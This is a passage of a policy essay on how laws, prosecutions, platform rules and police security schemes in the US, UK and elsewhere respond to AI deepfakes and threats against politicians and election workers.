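Laws on intimate images don't cover a fake video of an election official being shot. Prosecutors would have to treat it as a threat, and in the United States the Supreme Court has limited when they can do so. *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023) concerned a man who sent a singer hundreds of unwanted Facebook messages. The court ruled that the state had to prove he was at least reckless, meaning he was aware others could regard his messages as threatening violence and sent them anyway.

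A person who sends a wordless AI video of a murder can claim that it was a dark joke. But generative AI may make recklessness easier to prove. Investigators may be able to obtain the prompts if the sender used a company's chatbot rather than an open-weight model. Someone who asked for a video that would "scare her into quitting" can hardly claim not to have understood its effect.

In England and Wales, the Online Safety Act 2023 made it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, to send a message that conveys a threat of death or serious harm. The sender must have intended the recipient to fear that someone would carry out the threat, or been reckless about causing that fear. The test is similar to the American one, and neither covers a fake that degrades someone without threatening them.

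Some American states have also passed laws to protect election workers. Nevada, for example, made it a felony in 2023 to threaten or intimidate them over their duties. These laws can increase the penalty, but the Supreme Court's limits on what counts as a threat still apply.

British courts can already ban people from elected office for five years if they intimidate candidates, campaigners or office-holders. The Representation of the People Bill would extend this to people who intimidate electoral staff. The UK government concedes that a ban "does nothing to prevent those who have no interest in standing", so the bill would also require courts to treat hostility towards people involved in elections as a reason for a tougher sentence.

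Both measures require a conviction, so they would affect very few cases unless more candidates report abuse and the police can identify whoever is responsible.

The bill would also close a gap in the protection of home addresses. Candidates can already keep theirs off the ballot paper, but those who act as their own election agent, mostly people with small campaigns, still have to publish it on another notice. The change would make doxxing a bit harder, though a chatbot could still find the address elsewhere.

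Some MPs and peers want the bill to go further. During its committee stage in the Commons, the Conservative MP Paul Holmes proposed adding candidates' relatives and staff to the protected groups, because harassers who fail to silence a candidate "turn to the people around them" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). By October, 17 members of the Lords had proposed 20 amendments based on ideas from the Women's Democracy Group, according to Elect Her's *Twenty amendments carrying our proposals are now on the order paper*. Separately, the Crime and Policing Act gives police new powers to deal with protests outside the homes of MPs and other office-holders.

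Brazil has a law that fits degrading fakes better. Since 2021 its electoral code has made it a crime to harass, humiliate, persecute or threaten a woman candidate or office-holder "by any means", with one to four years in prison. Prosecutors must show that the accused used contempt or discrimination based on her sex, colour, race or ethnicity and wanted to obstruct her campaign or her work in office. If the racist clips of Arooj Shah had appeared in Brazil, prosecutors could have considered this charge even though the clips were neither sexual nor threatening. The law doesn't protect men or poll workers, and it can be hard to prove what an anonymous harasser wanted.

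### Prosecutions and seizures

The first conviction under the Take It Down Act came in April 2026, when an Ohio man pleaded guilty to making and distributing AI-generated intimate images, some depicting minors, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Klobuchar Mark One Year of TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026). The following month, federal prosecutors in New York charged two men in separate cases whose alleged victims included elected officials.

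U.S. prosecutors accuse Cornelius Shannon of publishing at least 360 albums of deepfake pornography depicting about 90 women, and Arturo Hernandez of publishing about 113 albums depicting roughly 50 women, including some who weren't public figures. Viewers had opened Shannon's material millions of times, according to *Two Individuals Arrested for Publishing AI Deepfake Pornography* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of New York). Both men are presumed innocent, and each faces up to two years in prison if convicted.

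These cases show that police can identify some uploaders, but prolific uploaders leave far more evidence than someone who posts a single fake of a councillor from a throwaway account. Police may also prioritise prolific uploaders because they have so many victims.

Authorities can close a site without first catching its owner. In June 2026 the US government seized CFake and a related domain, the first such seizure under the Act. According to *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of New Jersey, the site had published hundreds of thousands of sexual fakes of women, including legislators and heads of state.

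Italian police had told the Americans about the website CFake. American investigators gathered evidence and shared it with France under the Budapest Convention, a treaty on cybercrime, and French police then arrested someone in Nice and seized cryptocurrency. The Council of Europe's *Domain names publishing nude digital forgeries of famous women seized* credits the treaty with making the operation possible. Police can sometimes reach foreign operators, but stopping this one website took three countries, and doing the same in the last week of a campaign would be difficult.

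In September the Manhattan District Attorney, Alvin Bragg, seized 12 domains that sold or published sexual deepfakes of about 1,200 people, including politicians. (Shultz's count of eight presumably covers only the domains in the audit.) His office calls this the largest known seizure of celebrity deepfake sites and plans to watch for the same sites reappearing under new names (*Manhattan D.A.’s Office Seizes Domains Of 12 Illegal Websites*, 2026).

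The case began with a complaint from one woman, and the other 1,200 or so people depicted had to wait until she found the images and was willing to report them. *Manhattan DA seizes 12 deepfake porn sites* (Lane, 2026) reports that Bragg had charged nobody when he announced the seizures, and that the state law behind them carries at most a year in jail. Bragg wanted to start with the people who host the images, which seems sensible because closing one host can help hundreds of victims.

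Regulators responded quickly when Grok began generating images on X that undressed people. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked the chatbot in January 2026, and Ofcom and the European Commission opened investigations into X the same month. Reuters reporters could still get sexualised images from Grok after X announced its restrictions, so the UK government overstated the result when it said in a press release that ministers' criticism had got the function removed.

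The episode also exposed a gap in British law, which applied more clearly to images users shared on X than to images a chatbot made for one person. The Crime and Policing Act lets ministers extend the Online Safety Act to chatbots it doesn't yet cover, but they still have to write the regulations.

### Free speech

Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the Take It Down Act said its wording was too broad and could lead to censorship. The removal rule is the easiest part to criticise, and the law firm Latham & Watkins expects it to encourage "a somewhat aggressive approach" to removing content. The criminal offence is much narrower, and it requires realism, which protects cartoons and obvious caricatures.

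Free speech objections are stronger against laws that cover political deepfakes in general. In 2024 California banned people from spreading materially deceptive fakes of candidates and election officials around an election. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody advertisement imitating Kamala Harris's voice, sued. A federal judge blocked most of the law that autumn and struck it down in August 2025 for violating the right to free speech. The judge also rejected a companion law that would have made large platforms remove or label such fakes, because it conflicted with Section 230.

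South Korea has gone further than California tried to. Since January 2024 it has banned deepfakes used for campaigning in the 90 days before an election, even if they are labeled, with penalties of up to seven years in prison. The ban is simple to understand and could stop some late smears, but it also covers harmless satire when voters pay most attention to politics.

In December 2026, British ministers rejected a ban on deepfakes of politicians because there is no reliable way to tell whether someone made content with AI (Mortimer, 2026, *Ministers Reject Ban on AI Deepfakes of Politicians*). This is a problem for a law that applies only to AI, but less so for one that applies to any false depiction, however it was made, as the American offence does with sexual images. The stronger reason to reject a general ban is that it would cover too much legitimate mockery.

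The best reply to the free speech objection is that a ban on sexual fakes still lets people express any political opinion. Someone who thinks a minister is corrupt or incompetent can say so in an article, a cartoon or a parody song, and a realistic picture of her naked would add nothing to the argument. Such pictures can also reduce political speech, since some targets stop posting, campaigning or standing for office. According to Semblen, the Center for Democracy & Technology, which often opposes restrictions on online speech, endorsed an earlier version of the DEFIANCE Act because it expected the bill to have little effect on valuable speech.

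Senator Cynthia Lummis objected to that earlier version because platforms trying in good faith to remove deepfakes could face many lawsuits. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, sees the current bill as a way to pursue the people who make and spread the images rather than the platforms. If courts read it that way, the bill is less likely than the 48-hour rule to make platforms remove lawful jokes.

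This reply doesn't work as well for fakes that aren't sexual, because ridicule and exaggeration are normal parts of politics. For such fakes, punishing threats and deliberate, persistent harassment is safer than banning a type of image. Prosecutors could then act against someone who sends a mayor dozens of fake videos of her death, without having to decide whether a cartoon about her budget is fair.

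## Security and support for people under threat

After a fake is taken down, the woman it depicts may still not know whether its maker knows where she lives. She may also need the police to assess how dangerous the sender is, a security camera at her front door, a lawyer or a counsellor. How much of this help she gets depends largely on her role. National legislators tend to get the most, while losing candidates and election workers tend to get the least.

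Help often starts with a threat assessment, in which police or security staff judge whether the sender could carry out the threat and seems to be preparing to do so. AI makes part of this harder because a detailed video of someone's murder used to suggest that its maker had spent many hours thinking about the target, but a person can now make one in minutes on a whim. Assessors therefore have reason to give more weight to behaviour that still takes effort, such as visiting the target's street.

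### British police schemes and private guards

Police in Britain run two security networks for politicians. Operation Bridger, which began after the MP Jo Cox was murdered in 2016, covers MPs' security away from Parliament. Operation Ford began in 2024 and covers other elected officials, and every police force has a funded adviser for them. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, also provides private guards for some people at high risk.

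Much of the public information about these schemes comes from the Speaker's Conference, a committee of MPs that studied the security of MPs and candidates. It published official replies to its recommendations in March 2026. According to the government's reply, the extra funding for police and private security before the 2024 general election was £31 million. The private security scheme covered 532 events for 206 candidates, roughly one in 22 of the about 4,500 who stood. Many of the others may not have needed or wanted a guard, so the figure doesn't show how many candidates went without protection they needed.

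In 2024, police offered every candidate a briefing with basic advice, but only about 25 percent attended, according to an official in the Speaker's Conference's *Security of Candidates* (2025), a transcript of evidence from ministers and civil servants. One obstacle was that nomination papers often gave contact details for the candidate's agent rather than the candidate. The government plans to add an optional form so that police can contact candidates directly.

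The quality of the response also varied. The Speaker, Lindsay Hoyle, told the same hearing that a man who had already been warned to stay away came onto his drive during the 2024 campaign while his wife was alone in the house. The police first suggested calling the non-emergency number or filling in an online form. Hoyle then contacted Parliament's head of security, an option a first-time council candidate would not have had, and a chief inspector came to the house and had the man arrested.

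Police have since tried to make their response more consistent. Every force now has a superintendent who coordinates Operation Bridger, and there is a national police lead for defending democracy, according to Parallel Parliament's *Defending Democracy Taskforce Debate* (2026). In October 2026, after the murder of the former minister Ann Widdecombe, the government extended dedicated police support to peers, former MPs, party spokespeople and party leaders outside Parliament. The Home Office's *Root-and-branch review of security for those in public life* (2026) also announced an independent review of whether the protection is adequate and the money is well spent.

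Police can't assess threats they don't know about. In their reply to the Speaker's Conference, they said that only 9 percent of candidates had reported incidents in recent elections, and blamed this on confusion about what counts as a crime. If that means 9 percent of all candidates, and just over half of them faced abuse, about one in six of those who faced abuse went to the police, which is close to the 15 percent in the Electoral Commission's 2026 survey.

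### American lawmakers and election offices

In July 2025, a month after a gunman killed the Minnesota state legislator Melissa Hortman at her home, the House of Representatives doubled its members' home security allowance to $20,000 and raised the limit for personal security from $150 to $5,000 a month. It raised the monthly limit again that autumn. Since January 2025, Federal Election Commission rules have also explicitly allowed federal candidates and officeholders to spend campaign donations on guards, cameras, locks and cybersecurity if the danger arises from their political role.

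Federal support for election offices, by contrast, has shrunk. In 2023 and 2024, CISA carried out more than 1,300 physical security assessments for local election jurisdictions, according to *Written Statement of Lawrence D. Norden* (Norden, 2026), testimony to Democratic members of a congressional committee. Since early 2025 the Trump administration has greatly reduced CISA's services for election officials and removed the experts who ran them. It also stopped funding the national network through which election offices warned each other about threats.

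The old service never reached everyone. The Brennan Center's 2026 survey went to 8,760 officials, so 1,300 assessments would have covered roughly one in seven of them, assuming one official per office and no repeat visits. But 75 percent of those who responded said their state or local government had provided no additional resources to address the federal cuts. Norden reports that only 6 percent thought the state and local response had fully made up for the cuts.

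Some replacements for federal support exist. At least 13 states have bought memberships in a cybersecurity network that used to have federal funding, and former CISA staff helped launch a service that sends election officials security advice. These should help an office whose computers are under attack, but they are less useful to a clerk who wants someone to inspect the building's physical security.

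The cuts have also damaged trust, which new money may not restore. In June 2025 hackers replaced candidates' photographs on an Arizona state website with pictures of Ayatollah Khomeini. Arizona's secretary of state, Adrian Fontes, delayed telling CISA because his office no longer trusted the agency to cooperate in good faith.

Some states help election workers hide their home addresses. California has let them join its Safe at Home programme since 2023. Members get a substitute address to use in public records, and the state forwards their post. The programme can't take back an address that data brokers have already sold. According to the FBI, the man accused of killing Hortman had a notebook listing people-search websites, which can reveal a target's home address without a chatbot.

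### One threat, two targets

Suppose someone uses AI to make a video of a member of Congress being shot outside her house, then sends a similar video to a deputy clerk in a small county election office. This example is hypothetical because the best-documented threats against county election workers didn't involve AI.

When a threatening video targets a congresswoman, her staff will probably see it before she does. They can pass it to the US Capitol Police, who have specialists in assessing threats against members and can ask her local police to watch her house. An election clerk may open a similar video herself while answering voters' emails. She has to call the county sheriff or local police, who may never have handled a threat against an election worker. Her boss may already know whom to call, since 80 percent of officials in the Brennan Center's survey planned to coordinate with law enforcement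 in 2026.

Next, both women want cameras at home. The congresswoman can use her House allowance or, if that runs out, her campaign funds. The clerk has no campaign fund. She can ask the county to pay, but if it refuses, she may have to buy the cameras herself. *Local Election Official Survey Shows We Have More Work to Do* (2026), from CSSE, a committee of election and police leaders, reports that 22 percent of local officials have had budget requests denied.

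The difference in support between a congresswoman and a clerk matters most when the police never find the person who sent a threat. The congresswoman still has her cameras, perhaps a guard, and a police unit that knows her file, while the clerk may have only a case number. If the police do find the sender, prosecutors can bring charges in either case.

Even legislators don't always get help, however. The British MP George Freeman learned about the fake video of him changing parties when friends and colleagues sent him furious messages. Meta told him the video broke none of its guidelines, and the police found no law against it, according to The Observer's *Deepfakes are undermining faith in politics* (2026). These responses are partly explained by the fact that the video was neither sexual nor threatening. Freeman could then discuss changing the law with the Speaker and MPs from other parties,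 which a county clerk probably couldn't do.

### Warning candidates about fakes

Politicians often learn about a fake from friends or strangers, as Freeman and Cara Hunter did. Britain's Electoral Commission wants to tell candidates within three hours of a significant deepfake appearing on social media, because it thinks a post can go viral in that time. It tested a system around the May 2026 elections in England, Scotland and Wales. Software looked for possible deepfakes, and a human analyst checked each one before the Commission acted. The Commission could ask platforms to remove a post but couldn't order them to.

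The software analysed about three million posts and flagged 147. Staff judged ten of these to be seriously misleading and referred them to social media companies or the police, according to Ball (2026), in *UK Election Watchdog Develops AI System to Flag Deepfakes Within 3 Hours*. The Commission's chief executive, Vijay Rangarajan, said the posts hadn't had much effect.

Reviewing 147 posts is manageable, so the system could probably run during a general election. But the results don't show how many fakes the software missed. A good way to measure this would be to add harmless fakes to the posts the software analyses and count how many it finds. Checking a random sample of the unflagged posts wouldn't help much, because fakes are so rare that even 10,000 posts might contain none.

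The system would probably do little for many victims of sexual fakes. It scans public platforms, so it wouldn't find an image shared in a WhatsApp group, as the one of Gráinne Seoige was. Rangarajan is also mainly worried about fakes that could disrupt an election, such as the video in which Catherine Connolly seemed to withdraw from Ireland's presidential race. An obviously fake nude might not meet the Commission's threshold, even if it devastated the candidate.

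Rangarajan doubts that the Commission is the right body for large-scale monitoring and thinks others could do it better. Whoever does the monitoring should let candidates nominate someone else to receive the warnings. Otherwise a candidate could get a warning about a violent fake of herself minutes before a debate.

### Help from lawyers, parties and charities

Suing a harasser is slow and expensive, and most police schemes don't help with it. In Germany, the nonprofit HateAid counsels people who face online abuse, helps them save evidence and pays for some of their lawsuits. If a client wins damages, the money goes towards other people's cases. In 2019, with HateAid's support, the Green politician Renate Künast went to court to find out who had posted sexual insults about her on Facebook. Germany's constitutional court didn't rule in her favour until December 2021. Few local candidates could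 have afforded such a long case on their own.

Candidates have no employer in politics until they win, so parties are an obvious source of help. According to Beyond the Vote (2025), a website that summarises parliamentary reports, the Speaker's Conference concluded that parties owe candidates a duty of care during elections, in proportion to the party's size and resources. That is reasonable, but it leaves small-party candidates with less help and independents with none.

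Support may also need to continue after polling day. Seoige spent two years recovering from the fake image of her, according to Elect Her's *Women politics and AI*. She lost the election, so she didn't have the support that a parliament offers its members. Parties could easily fix this by promising a set number of counselling sessions to any candidate who faces serious abuse, whether or not she wins.

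Demand for in-person help can be high. In New Zealand, Parliament's security team handled 216 requests for advice or support in three weeks of the 2026 election campaign and went out 81 times, according to figures obtained by the broadcaster RNZ and reported in News Wire's *Threats against New Zealand MPs rise astronomically, Speaker says* (2026). That is about ten requests and four deployments a day. The team had added capacity before the campaign, which may have encouraged MPs to ask for help more often.

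A service for sitting MPs gives them an advantage over challengers, who may face the same crowds without it. Canada tried to close that gap in its 2025 federal election by offering private security to candidates who felt intimidated but didn't qualify for police protection.

### The price of protection

Security advice can make it harder to campaign. The MP Mark Tami told the Speaker's Conference that some police officers didn't understand what candidates do. An officer might sensibly advise against knocking on strangers' doors because it is risky. But it is also one of the main ways for an unknown candidate to meet voters, so a candidate who follows the advice may lose the election.

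The British Parliament is testing online contact forms as a way to reduce abusive email to MPs. A form can slow down someone who sends messages by hand, but software can fill in forms too. Forms also add a step for constituents who need help, and some will find that step difficult.

Paying for security out of campaign funds favours candidates who raise a lot of money. At an assumed $50 an hour, a guard working twenty hours a week for ten weeks would cost $10,000. That would be a small expense for a Senate campaign, but a first-time House candidate might need the money for leaflets. A candidate who faces more abuse because of her sex or race would also have to spend more of her donations on safety than her opponent. Public funding, as in Britain, is fairer, though someone then has to decide which candidates are at enough risk to qualify.

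Victims also have to keep evidence of the abuse. The British government says police often struggle to bring harassers to justice because well-meaning staff delete abusive messages to protect the politician. Staff should save a copy of a message before they hide it, but somebody still has to read it. In an MP's office that may be a junior assistant, and in a small campaign it is often the candidate or her partner. Paying trained people outside the campaign to sort and store the abuse would be a better use of money than telling victims to keep a diary of it.

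### Does any of it work?

These figures mostly cover money, events, requests and assessments, and none of them shows that protection reduces harm or keeps people in their jobs. In a review after the 2024 election, the British government found that problems sharing candidates' contact details had slowed the police. That finding is useful for running the service, but it doesn't show whether the service prevents attacks.

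Surveys can't show whether the new measures work either. According to the Home Office, the share of candidates who experienced harassment or intimidation was the same at the May 2026 local elections as at the 2024 general election. The measures may still have helped, because protection could make abuse less dangerous without making it less common. Guards can't stop people from making deepfakes, even if they keep hecklers at a distance.

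American evidence has similar gaps. CSSE says the 2024 election went smoothly despite hundreds of bomb threats because police and election offices had planned ahead. That's plausible, but most of the threats were hoaxes, so places that hadn't planned might have managed too. It also compares the 62 percent of officials who coordinated with police in 2024 with the 80 percent who planned to in 2026. Some of those officials may not have followed through, so the real increase could be smaller.

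Norden reports that the Justice Department's task force on election threats brought more than 20 prosecutions. These may have deterred some people, but many officials received threats that never led to a prosecution. A harasser who follows the news could conclude that the risk of punishment is low.

A simple comparison of people with and without protection would be misleading. Police give guards to those in the most danger, so protected politicians would probably suffer more incidents than others even if the guards were very effective. The Speaker's Conference doubted that protection alone is enough. According to Beyond the Vote's *The Speaker's Conference on the security of MPs, candidates and elections* (2025), the conference's second report called for reducing the threat itself through citizenship education, more consistent criminal justice and stronger regulation of social media.

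Researchers could learn as much from offering protection at random to election offices as to likely candidates. A country that can't afford to assess every office in the same year could choose the first ones by lottery, then check whether their staff stay longer than staff at offices still waiting. Offices in immediate danger should get help straight away and be left out of the lottery.
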